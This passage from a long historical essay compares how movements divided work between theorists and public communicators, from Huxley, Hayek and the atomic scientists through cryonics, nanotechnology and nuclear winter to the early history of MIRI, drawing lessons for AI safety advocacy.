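Huxley and Darwin coordinated better later on. In January 1862 Huxley wrote that he had moved closer to Darwin's view and expected experiments to settle the sterility question. Darwin read the texts of Huxley's six lectures to working men on the causes of living nature, the last of which was published as *A Critical Examination of the Position of Mr. Darwin's Work*. He was delighted with the fourth and fifth, and in December 1862 he sent Huxley comments on fantail pigeons, hybrids and a geological diagram. Few makers of AI safety videos have their work checked this way by the person whose theory they are explaining.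 But Huxley still objected in the 1890s that the logical foundation of natural selection was incomplete until breeders produced mutually infertile varieties.

Darwin also worried that public work would take Huxley away from research. In a letter of 20 July 1860 he told Huxley that "my unaided Book would have done absolutely nothing", which is strong testimony for the value of communicators, although Darwin was a grateful man writing to a friend who had just defended him. In the same letter he begged Huxley not to take on a scientific review journal, because reviews were temporary and very few people in England could do the original research that Huxley could. Huxley answered that he must waste himself "willy-nilly" and took the job. A movement with few able theorists loses research whenever one of them turns to the public, and counting readers does not measure that loss.

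By the end of the nineteenth century, most educated people in Britain accepted evolution but not natural selection as its main cause, which biologists took several more decades to accept. The public's view matched that of Huxley, who was sure of evolution but doubted natural selection. Clark University's *Darwin's Bulldog* describes him as a defender of evolution but not of natural selection as its explanation. His influence was only part of the reason the public held this view, since many other biologists shared his doubts and no one yet understood heredity.

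Smith, drawing on the historian Bernard Lightman, says that Huxley began to popularise science aggressively only about ten years after Oxford, when he noticed that people were learning about Darwin from bestsellers by clergymen and other non-scientists. These writers had filled a gap left by the Darwinians, and they presented evolution as the working out of God's plan.

### The Oxford debate and its legend

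The famous story about Huxley is set at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Oxford on 30 June 1860. Samuel Wilberforce, the Bishop of Oxford, asks him whether he claims descent from an ape through his grandfather or his grandmother. Huxley replies that he would rather be descended from an ape than from a bishop who twisted the facts. The story ends with the crowd taking Huxley's side and science breaking free of the church.

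Smith calls most of this account tendentious and some of it untrue. There was no formal debate. Between 400 and 700 people came to a talk by the American chemist John William Draper, mainly because of a rumour that Wilberforce would use the discussion afterwards to attack Darwin. He did so for half an hour, mostly on scientific grounds. He argued that domestic breeds return to their old form once people stop managing them, and that crosses between species are sterile. The second point was close to Huxley's own objection. When Darwin read the same case in Wilberforce's written review, he thought it "uncommonly clever".

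Huxley had meant to go home before the session. Robert Chambers persuaded him to stay by accusing him of deserting the cause. Chambers had anonymously written an earlier bestseller on evolution, which Huxley had savaged in a review.

Nobody knows exactly what Huxley and Wilberforce said to each other. In a letter two months later, Huxley said he had preferred an ape to a gifted and influential man who brought ridicule into a serious scientific discussion, but he denied saying that he would rather be an ape than a bishop. Wilberforce left sure that he had won, and Hooker thought Huxley's reply had not persuaded the audience. Hooker spoke last and gave the longest defence of Darwin's theory.

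Few people outside the room heard about it. The longest account historians had known of, in the weekly *Athenaeum*, left out the exchange. England (2017), in *Censoring Huxley and Wilberforce*, found a fuller report in a local paper, the *Oxford Chronicle*, and concluded that someone had cut objectionable material from the *Athenaeum* version.

The legend came more than twenty years later, when Darwin's son Francis and Huxley's son Leonard put it into their fathers' biographies, relying heavily on the recollections of old allies. It then spread to popular histories and a standard anthology of English literature. So later communicators on the winning side largely created the best-known example of a communicator beating an opponent in public.

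Darwin's view of the day at Oxford, written at the time, was more modest and probably more accurate. He wrote that it had done the subject great good by showing that "a few first-rate men are not afraid of expressing their opinion". That was most likely to impress other scientists. The day may have raised the theory's credibility among them, but it did very little to spread the theory more widely.

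### Hayek's secondhand dealers in ideas

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist at the London School of Economics, thought that central planning threatened political freedom. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), the closest thing his movement had to a theory of public communication, he claimed that "secondhand dealers in ideas" decide what a democracy will believe a generation later. He meant journalists, teachers, ministers, novelists and cartoonists, and also scientists and doctors when they talk about subjects other than their own. He thought such people had to hear of new ideas before their audience did and talk about them readily, but needed no special knowledge of anything.

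Intellectuals also choose which experts the public hears. Hayek, an economist himself, thought that a majority of economists had never favoured socialism or protectionism, yet the intellectuals had taken up the views of a minority "of rather doubtful standing". He did not accuse them of bad faith. He thought they knew little about any particular issue, and so judged a new idea by how well it fitted the general ideas they already held.

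According to Hayek, socialists had understood this and courted the intellectuals, while conservatives appealed directly to voters and failed. He wanted believers in free markets to copy the socialists by working out a "liberal Utopia" (liberal in the old sense of favouring free markets and limited government), ignoring what looked politically possible, and leaving the compromises to politicians. He warned that a theorist who advises people in power soon has to be "practical" and "sensible" to keep influencing them, and so gives up the long-range thinking that would change opinion more. AI safety advocates who chose to work with people in power have faced the same trade-off.

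Hayek's essay contains no data, and its explanation of why his side was losing is a very convenient one. But it describes a division of work that the two roles of theorist and communicator don't capture. His theorists try to persuade people who already have audiences, rather than hiring anyone to carry their message. Those people then pass the ideas on in their own words, so nobody in the movement controls the result.

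### One book in several sizes

In 1947 Hayek brought sympathetic scholars together in Switzerland and founded the Mont Pèlerin Society, which gave free-market theorists their own forum. Its members read and discussed papers, and the society did not run a public campaign.

The public already had *The Road to Serfdom*, which Hayek had published in Britain in March 1944. John Blundell tells its story in his introduction to a 2005 edition. The British publisher reprinted the book five times in fifteen months but still could not meet demand, because paper was rationed. In April 1945 *Reader's Digest* put a condensed version at the front of an issue with a print run in the hundreds of thousands. The Book-of-the-Month Club distributed another 600,000 copies of the condensed version (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 1999). Hayek was on a ship to America when the *Reader's Digest* issue came out. He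 landed as a celebrity and found 3,000 people waiting at a lecture hall in New York.

Hayek had thought the book impossible to condense, and he always praised the editors' work. Their version kept a section on "the liberal way of planning" and another on "two kinds of security", where he accepted that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum income without endangering freedom. A cartoon version that *Look* magazine ran the same year left out these points and showed, in eighteen pictures, wartime planning leading to a firing squad.

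Hayek's condition about inevitability was the one most distorted. In 1976 he complained that people took him to say that any step towards socialism was bound to end in totalitarianism, when he had described only a danger. Admirers made this mistake too. In the 2005 edition of *The Road to Serfdom*, Edwin Feulner, who ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, credits him with explaining how socialism "inevitably leads to 'serfdom'". But Hayek shares the blame, because in jacket notes for the first edition he called totalitarianism one of the "inseparable manifestations" of socialism.

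The book's success may have harmed Hayek's standing among economists. According to the Dallas Fed, academics slowly became less friendly towards him after it came out. But most of the profession was moving towards John Maynard Keynes in those years anyway, and Hayek was moving away from technical economics, which could also explain the change. Any damage was not permanent, since he shared the Nobel prize in 1974.

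Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot, was a keen reader of the condensed version. By his account, he visited Hayek in 1945 and said he was going into politics, and Hayek told him to reach the intellectuals instead, because politicians would follow. Hayek could never remember the meeting. Blundell, who pieced the story together, had good reason to like it because he was director of the institute that Fisher founded.

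Fisher made a fortune from factory-farmed chickens and set up the Institute of Economic Affairs in London in 1955. The institute settled on short monographs, mostly by academics, in plain English that laypeople could follow and experts could still use. The theorists wrote these public versions of their work themselves, and professional editors commissioned them and kept out the jargon. This should preserve the ideas more faithfully than a condensation by strangers does, though for a much smaller audience. The institute's first book had a print run of 2,000, which sold out.

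Blundell counts the end of resale price maintenance in 1964 as the institute's first clear success. The practice had let British manufacturers stop shops from discounting their goods. The institute had published a study against it in 1960, but Blundell doesn't show that the study changed any minister's mind. By his count, about 100 similar institutes were operating in 76 countries at the end of the 1990s.

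### Milton Friedman in both roles

Milton Friedman, who taught at the University of Chicago and attended the first Mont Pèlerin meeting, did both the specialist work and the public work himself. *A Monetary History of the United States*, which he published with Anna Schwartz in 1963, changed how economists understood the Great Depression. He wrote a column in *Newsweek* from 1966 to 1984 and presented a ten-part television series, *Free to Choose*, in 1980. He had long been famous when he won the Nobel prize in 1976, so he did not lose his standing as an economist by becoming a celebrity.

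Friedman's public version was looser than his research. He and Schwartz had shown that the American money supply fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933, and they blamed the Federal Reserve, the central bank, for allowing it. In *Newsweek* he told readers that government mismanagement had produced the Depression. The economist Paul Krugman objected in a 2007 essay that readers would think the government should have kept out of the way, whereas the research implied that the central bank should have done more. Schwartz disputed Krugman's portrait of her co-author. The *Newsweek* claim is defensible, since a central bank can mismanage the economy by failing to act. But Krugman was probably right about how most readers would take it, and Friedman, who knew the research well, must have seen the difference.

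### Luck and business money

The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know whether a young field such as AI risk could succeed as the free-market movement had. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, its researcher Muehlhauser (2017) skimmed histories by both supporters and critics of the movement. He found the usual story, that a few patient thinkers followed Hayek's advice for thirty years and then won, roughly accurate but incomplete.

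This account of the free-market movement's success leaves out luck. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which was hard to explain with the dominant Keynesian theory, and the postwar system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. Free-market economists had an alternative ready, but they had not caused the crisis. The account also plays down the role of big business. Muehlhauser thinks the largest single reason for the movement's success may be that its policies could be expected to benefit corporations and the rich, who were unusually able to spread them and did so aggressively from the 1970s. A movement whose ideas don't make any particular group richer might follow Hayek's strategy and get much less from it. This is a problem for AI safety advocates, because many of the rules they want would cost some of the world's richest companies money.

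Business backing had drawbacks as well. Muehlhauser also studied American conservatives' efforts to change the law, using a history by Steven Teles. The conservatives' first public interest law firms depended on local businessmen, who dropped free-market principles whenever a government favour suited them. In 1980 a consultant, Michael Horowitz, told conservative donors that the movement needed to rely less on business and compete for students and professors. The legal scholar Henry Manne had already been running seminars that taught economics to judges, and by 1990 two-fifths of federal judges had attended one. Such seminars reach very few people, but the judges can ask questions and apply the answers in court.

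Muehlhauser stresses that these are impressions from quick reading, and nobody can separate the effects of luck, money and strategy in a single case. His objection still makes the free-market movement a much weaker model, because the movement had all three when it won.

### The atomic scientists

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had no public advocate like Huxley. They began arguing about its consequences before the public knew it existed. In June 1945 a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that other countries would have the bomb within a few years. It urged the government to demonstrate the weapon to representatives of other nations instead of using it on Japan without warning. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

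That autumn the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the body controlling atomic energy and would have severely punished breaches of secrecy. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York formed associations to fight it. The associations joined to form a national federation with an office in Washington, where young physicists went to lecture senators on nuclear fission. Lawyers helped to draft the rival bill, and a separate committee connected the scientists with churches, unions and women's groups that already had members to talk to.

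The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who had served on Franck's committee, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in December 1945. It began as a newsletter in which scientists argued with one another about policy. *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback published in March 1946, was written for the general public and sold about 100,000 copies. In it, Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan.

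The atomic scientists' technical claims stayed largely accurate in their public advocacy. They told the public that the bomb could not be kept secret for long and that no good defence against it was in sight. In *One World or None*, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that a determined country could build one in about five years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need far longer, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

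The book's title, *One World or None*, claimed that the only alternative to world control was ruin. Physicists knew better than anyone how fast another country could make plutonium, but they had no special knowledge of whether that claim was true. Eighty years later, there is no world control, and the ruin has not happened. Hayek similarly complained that people respect experts' opinions on subjects outside their expertise.

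Albert Einstein was the most extreme example. In 1939 he signed a letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, but he had no part in building it. In May 1946 he became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which the physicist Leo Szilard had done much to create and which raised money for public education. Einstein signed its appeal, warning that the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". He was the most famous scientist alive and his name attracted donors, but people who knew more about bombs did most of the committee's work.

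The scientists largely won on the domestic question. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave control to a commission of five civilians. The scientists had helped to bring this about, with the support of an ambitious senator, Brien McMahon, and eventually President Truman. But the commission went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons. The Act also created a committee through which the military could press its views, imposed tight secrecy and allowed the death penalty for some kinds of atomic spying.

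The atomic scientists failed to secure international control of atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of an American plan for an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry, such as uranium mines and plants for making bomb material. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and by the end of the year the talks were deadlocked. Better public communication in America could hardly have changed this, because the plan also needed the agreement of Stalin, whose own scientists were already working on a bomb.

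The scientists' tone may have made matters worse at home. The chemist Harold Urey opened a magazine article in January 1946 by writing, "I write this to frighten you." The historian Paul Boyer later argued that such fear prepared Americans to support nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union, the opposite of what the scientists wanted. Frightened readers can conclude that the world needs a common authority, or that their own country needs more bombs. Boyer's argument is plausible but hard to test, since Soviet conduct in eastern Europe was also pushing American opinion that way. AI safety advocates face a similar problem, because people convinced that superintelligent AI is coming may want to stop it, or may want to build it before China does.

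### What famous cases can show

Historians write about movements that people remember, and a good communicator makes a movement easier to remember. Suppose 100 movements had a gifted communicator and 100 did not, and 20 in each group succeeded, so communicators made no difference to success. If people later remember 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, three-quarters of the movements in the history books will have had a gifted communicator, and readers will naturally conclude that a movement needs one.

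Muehlhauser's sample has a milder form of this problem. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk and partly because good sources existed, though he did include cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, two fields that barely grew. Studying more failed movements would help, but they leave fewer archives, and fewer relatives to edit them.

A single well-documented case can still refute a general rule. Huxley's lecture at the Royal Institution shows that communicators are not always surer than theorists, and Friedman's career shows that television does not always ruin a scholar. The atomic scientists wrote their own message and still tied sound physics to a shaky political prediction, so public confusion can begin before outsiders take over the message.

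The cases don't show how common careful interpreters are, and Darwin's letters don't settle whether Huxley was one of many or a rare exception. The letters are valuable because Darwin wrote them within days or weeks of the events, before anyone knew the outcome. Francis Darwin and Leonard Huxley still produced the legend, even though they had many of the same letters when they wrote their fathers' biographies.

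## Case histories: cryonics, nanotechnology and nuclear winter

Anyone who doubted Huxley's lectures could check them against Darwin's book, which was already on sale. In three twentieth-century cases, a claim reached the public before most of the relevant specialists had examined it, or at about the same time. Specialists excluded the people behind cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but they took up nuclear winter as a research subject and have argued about it ever since.

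### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope that future medicine can repair and revive them. Its best-known founder, Robert Ettinger, taught mathematics and physics at a community college. In 1962 he privately printed *The Prospect of Immortality*. He posted copies to people listed in *Who's Who in America*, as Shoffstall recounts in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (2016). The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Frederik Pohl publicly vouched for the idea, though neither worked on freezing tissue. Doubleday published an expanded edition of the book in 1964.

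Evan Cooper had printed a similar book in 1962. He also founded the first cryonics organisation, edited its newsletter and organised the first major conference. But one early cryonicist estimated that only about 50 copies of Cooper's book circulated, and nearly all later histories leave him out. People remember Ettinger as the father of cryonics because he had the publisher.

The specialists best placed to judge the idea were cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living cells and tissues. Most of what is known about their quarrel with cryonicists comes from the cryonicists. *Cold War* (Mike Darwin, 1991) is the main account. In it, Darwin calls himself one of the "generals" and warns readers about his prejudices. Shoffstall describes himself as an outsider, but he worked from archives that cryonicists, including Mike Darwin, had opened to him.

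According to Mike Darwin, some cryobiologists were willing to work with cryonicists at first. Armand Karow took a grant from the New York cryonicists and wrote a column in their newsletter for nearly two years. In July 1968 Arthur Rowe, who later became one of the sternest critics of cryonics, advised by telephone on how to freeze the New York group's first patient. The account of the call comes from the caller's memory more than twenty years later, but Darwin also cites a friendly letter that Rowe wrote that December. Darwin says that by about 1970, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonicists' scientific advisory board to resign.

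In 1979 nine abandoned bodies turned up, thawed and decomposed, in a cryonics group's vault at Chatsworth, California. Three years later the Society for Cryobiology, the field's professional body, adopted a bylaw that let its board refuse or expel anyone who promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". About 46% of some 395 members voted, and 92% of those voters, roughly 167 people, approved. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), a blogger's collection, includes the bylaw, the vote and several drafts of a policy statement. The blogger found all of them on the website of Alcor, a cryonics organisation, and could find no other source.

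One of the Society's drafts put the prospects of reviving a frozen person at zero and called freezing for hire "an act more of fraud than of faith". Another put the prospects at "infinitesimally low". Mike Darwin threatened legal action over the fraud accusation, and members approved a milder text, which stated that the knowledge needed for revival did not yet exist and called freezing the dead "an act of faith, not science". The milder text was also more accurate, because nobody in 1982 could calculate the odds that medicine in the distant future would make revival possible, but cryobiologists did know that no existing method could store a whole mammal in liquid nitrogen and bring it back.

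The exclusion extended beyond cryonics itself. In 1985 cryonicists presented research on cooling living dogs after replacing their blood. Mike Darwin quotes minutes recording that the Society's board voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish the abstracts because publication "would be detrimental to the Society". A vice-president of the Society later said on television that the work had failed peer review. If the minutes are genuine, the board's stated reason did not concern the quality of the research.

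Cryobiologists feared that the public would blame them for extravagant promises that only cryonicists had made. People who wanted to know about cryonics often wrote to them by mistake. David Pegg, who was trying to preserve organs for transplant, complained that the media ignored his work in favour of the "cadaver freezers". Another director of the Society, Peter Mazur, told its lawyer that any association with cryonicists would damage a legitimate field and the careers of people in it.

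The Society removed the ban in December 2017, and Alcor's magazine, Cryonics (2018), announced that the Society was "no longer openly hostile". The Society has hardly changed its view of the science. In a 2018 statement, it called preserving a body for future revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

### Engines of Creation and the nanotechnology programme

Eric Drexler began with a technical paper, published in 1981 when he was a young engineer associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper, which few chemists noticed, compared the parts of living cells with the parts of machines and argued that people could learn to design their own molecular machinery.

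Drexler's popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), introduced the public to the word "nanotechnology". It described "assemblers", machines small enough to put molecules together piece by piece, which could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler foresaw material abundance, the repair of damaged cells and the settlement of space. He also warned that assemblers might escape control and copy themselves until they had consumed everything alive, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo". He did not publish the detailed technical case, *Nanosystems*, until 1992. Before then, chemists who wanted to judge whether any of this was possible had only one short article and the popular book.

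Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the use of the word "nanotechnology" through 327 newspaper articles, 262 items in the journal *Science*, the records of twelve congressional hearings and 16 interviews. Until 1991 the newspapers mostly used the word in Drexler's sense, often in reviews of science fiction novels. But in 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory had offered money for "nanotechnology" in a different sense, the making and measuring of things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. This definition covered a great deal of ordinary physics and chemistry and did not require assemblers.

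In the 1990s the two groups still mixed. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, gave keynote talks at conferences run by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded with Christine Peterson. Smalley later said that Drexler's ideas had drawn him into the field. Physicists and engineers also needed to interest Congress, which was spending heavily on medical research, so they borrowed the language of revolution. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers who wanted a big funding programme had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler".

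They got their programme in January 2000, when President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Public funding in the United States and Europe rose tenfold in five years, but Drexler's institute received none of the federal money.

### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983, argued that scientists tend to draw the line around science where it will protect their authority, funding or independence. Nanotechnology is a good example because the same people moved the line within a few years.

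Before 2000, a loose boundary suited researchers looking for money. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a novel about a murderous swarm of tiny machines, had a first printing of about 1.6 million copies. Prince Charles expressed concern about grey goo. European consumers had recently turned against genetically modified food, and researchers feared that they would reject nanotechnology too.

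The field's loose boundary had become dangerous, so nanotechnology researchers insisted on defining the field by size. They steered discussion of risk away from runaway machines and towards the possible toxicity of small particles, which they could test. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, said the research community had to "divorce itself from the lunatic fringe". Christine Peterson testified to Congress about the long-term dangers in April 2003, but nobody from her side took part in the national programme's large workshop on nanotechnology and society that December.

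Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, noted how selective this was. Official documents distanced the programme from Drexler's assemblers but promised invisible aircraft and computers millions of times faster than existing supercomputers. *Scientific American* had portrayed Drexler and his followers as comic eccentrics.

Some of the criticism of Drexler was ordinary scientific argument. In 2001 Smalley raised two objections to assemblers. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and the mechanical "fingers" needed to do this would not all fit, since they are made of atoms too. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

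Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, show that molecular machines can assemble complicated products to order. In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make, and that pushing molecules together does not by itself produce the desired reaction. Drexler said his designs used a different, dry chemistry, which he had set out in *Nanosystems*.

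Chemists could in principle settle that disagreement by experiment. But Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," and calling on other chemists to help undo the damage. Whether children were frightened has no bearing on whether assemblers can work. Smalley's technical objections could be correct even if his closing appeal was boundary work, so an outsider judging the chemistry has to consider the two separately.

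In 2006, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the kind of manufacturing Drexler had proposed. It found that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve, and recommended funding experiments that might show it. This was more favorable than Smalley's verdict, but it came after the main funding decisions.

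By then Drexler had told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo", and his institute was playing down self-replicating machines. The scientists had much less success with the public. Granqvist and Laurila found that the futurist picture persisted among laypeople, partly because the scientists also used the words "self-replication" and "revolution", but with different meanings. Drexler had lost credibility with scientists and officials but kept his public reach.

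### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the long cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in a 1982 paper in the journal *Ambio*. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then estimated how far temperatures would fall. Sagan was the only one most Americans had heard of, because of his television series *Cosmos*.

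About a hundred scientists reviewed the nuclear winter study at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, before it was made public. On 30 October Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers across the United States, and the next day he presented them at a Washington conference attended by the press. The paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December, so most atmospheric scientists could not check the calculations until nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article.

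The model was simple by later standards and treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or seasons. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons brought months of frost if the bombs fell on city centres. The paper acknowledged that the oceans would reduce the cooling, especially near coasts. A companion paper by Sagan and a group of biologists concluded that nobody could exclude human extinction.

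Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, ran a three-dimensional model in which winds carried heat inland from the oceans and rain washed out some of the smoke. In "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they reported that northern continents would cool in summer by roughly 10 to 15 degrees Celsius, compared with about 35 in the original paper's main case. They gave the theory's global apocalyptic conclusions "a vanishingly low level of probability", though they still expected the cold to ruin harvests. Journalists began to write about a "nuclear autumn".

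Sagan's credibility suffered more in 1991. That January, as war with Iraq began, he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to damage agriculture in South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky over the Persian Gulf and cooled the area by several degrees, but little of it reached the upper atmosphere, and it did not damage Asian harvests. Sagan later included the forecast in a list of his own mistakes. Critics also treated the failed forecast as a refutation of nuclear winter. It was weak evidence against the theory, because a burning city produces far more heat in one place than an oil well does, and heat lifts smoke. But Sagan had invited the comparison by presenting the fires as a smaller version of the same danger.

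Later climate models revived the prediction of a nuclear winter. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. The planet cooled by an average of 7 to 8 degrees and was still about 4 degrees colder than before after ten years. Sunlight heated the soot and lifted it well above the rain clouds, where it stayed for years. The models of the 1980s mostly could not simulate this effect. A smaller simulated war between India and Pakistan, with 5 million tonnes of soot, cooled the planet by more than a degree. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires themselves and concluded that far less soot from a war between India and Pakistan would rise high enough to affect the climate significantly.

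The 1983 paper's prediction of severe cold therefore looks more plausible than it did in 1986, though no later model has made human extinction look likely. The severity of the cold still depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which nobody can measure experimentally at the scale of a burning city. The later results also don't justify Sagan's timing, since he could not have known them in October 1983.

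The publicity reached heads of government quickly, which the free-market and cryonics campaigns did much later or not at all. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him to act. He may have been flattering the scientists, and he had strong economic reasons to cut weapons spending anyway.

### Effective or honest

Schneider described the conflict behind such decisions in *Discover* magazine in 1989, while discussing global warming. He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, had to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but as human beings they also wanted to reduce a danger. To do that they needed public support, which required media coverage, and this pushed them to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each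 scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

Critics have often quoted the passage without its last sentence, as proof that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose. Schneider protested that he had been describing a temptation, not recommending it. The missing sentence does change the meaning, but it expresses a hope without explaining how to achieve it. He later suggested that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and back each short statement with longer articles and books where anyone can find the caveats.

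Sagan's team came close to that standard in 1983. They had a full technical paper behind the magazine article, and publishing both on the same day would have let other scientists check one against the other. Drexler took six years to supply an equivalent technical work. Schneider's record also counts in his favour, since in 1986 he publicised a result that made nuclear war look less apocalyptic.

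### Did early publicity stunt these fields?

Muehlhauser thought that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology might have held back their own growth. Their advocates sought a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and they spoke dismissively of cryobiology and chemistry. Scientists in those fields resented the attention the advocates got, and some wrongly assumed that a lot of money had come with it. The scientists then kept the advocates out, which cut cryonics and nanotechnology off from the people and funds they most needed. After half a century of cryonics, only about 250 people had been frozen.

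But Muehlhauser says the doubtful feasibility of the basic claims may fully explain the slow growth, and that he does not know whether the quarrels made much difference.

The timing in cryonics fits his explanation only in part. Ettinger's book came out in 1964, but some cryobiologists were still helping in 1968, and the ban didn't come until 1982. Mike Darwin gave a slide show about freezing patients at the Society's 1981 meeting, and an unnamed cryobiologist told him that this triggered the ban. The bodies at Chatsworth are at least as plausible a reason. Mike Darwin also maintains that cryonicists stayed polite until the mid-1970s and turned aggressive only after years of attacks. If so, their disparagement was more a result of the quarrel than its cause. But he is not a neutral source, and the same article calls cryobiology "a drab, overspecialized discipline". Muehlhauser took most of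 his account of the cryobiologists' actions from this article, so he can't serve as an independent check on it.

Publicity probably hurt Drexler's nanotechnology research programme, since it gave chemists a reason to keep away from him. But it also helped create public and political interest in the word "nanotechnology", which benefited thousands of other researchers.

Cryonics and nanotechnology are also too closely linked to count as two separate tests. CASTAC's *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization* describes how Drexler met cryonicists through a society of space enthusiasts before he wrote *Engines of Creation*, which has a chapter on cryonics. Cryonicists in turn relied on his proposed machines to repair frozen people, so a chemist who thought one idea absurd had reason to doubt the other.

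The same society had formed around the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who planned cities in space. O'Neill also sought publicity early, but according to McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, he based his plans on detailed engineering calculations, including a price of about $30 billion for the first colony. *The New York Times* put his 1974 conference on its front page, he testified before Congress, and NASA's Ames Research Center hosted a summer study with about thirty participants. O'Neill had good relations with established institutions and experts in neighbouring fields, but these did not make the project affordable, and there are still no cities in space.

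Nuclear winter shows that early publicity need not prevent further research in a field either. Government agencies paid for more studies, and other groups ran the scenario on better models. Sagan's co-authors already worked on atmospheres, so they were not outsiders to the field. Sceptics could also test their claim on a computer, whereas cryonicists were asking cryobiologists to accept a promise about the distant future.

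Separating the effect of publicity from that of feasibility would take a larger comparison, for which nobody has the data. Independent specialists would have to rate the feasibility of, say, a hundred speculative proposals before any of them became famous, because chemists who have just read about grey goo, for example, are no longer neutral judges of assemblers. Someone would then have to follow the proposals for twenty years. If early publicity stunts growth, proposals that went to the public first should grow more slowly than others with the same rating, whereas there should be no such difference if feasibility explains everything.

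The closest comparison for cryonics is the preservation of single organs, which faces many of the same physical obstacles but doesn't promise to revive the dead. This research had respectable scientists and little publicity, but it was still slow. Britain's Medical Research Council stopped funding Pegg's unit in 1991, after nearly fifteen years in which, by Mike Darwin's unfriendly account, Pegg had made no significant progress. A team at the University of Minnesota reported only in 2023 that rats could live on transplanted kidneys stored in deep cold for up to 100 days. Darwin blames the quarrel for this slowness too, because it kept cryonicists' money and enthusiasm out of organ research. But surgeons had patients waiting for kidneys, and success in rats still took until 2023, so the difficulty of the problem probably held cryonics back more than Ettinger's publicity did.

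## Case history: AI safety organisations from 2000 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in AI safety, gave up most of its public outreach in 2013 to do mathematics. Ten years later it gave up most of its alignment research to address the public. MIRI published its reasons both times, so its history is unusually good evidence of why a movement changes how it divides work between communicators and theorists. It is weaker evidence of what each change achieved, because MIRI wrote most of the record itself.

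### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI, its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment.

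For years Yudkowsky was both its main theorist and its main popular writer. When readers of his blog resisted his arguments, he wrote a long series of essays on how to reason, now known as the Sequences. Between 2010 and 2015 he also wrote a Harry Potter novel, which New Statesman (2025) puts at 661,619 words, hoping to introduce more people to the same ideas. DT Next's *DoomsdAI* reports that its writer routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that the novel inspired their choice of career. The essay *Read the Sequences* credits Yudkowsky's writing with drawing in many people who now do valuable work in effective altruism.

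Few popularisers can claim as much, though the testimony comes only from people who liked the novel. Some of the recruits joined Yudkowsky's institute, but others went to OpenAI and Google, whose work on superintelligence he now wants governments to stop.

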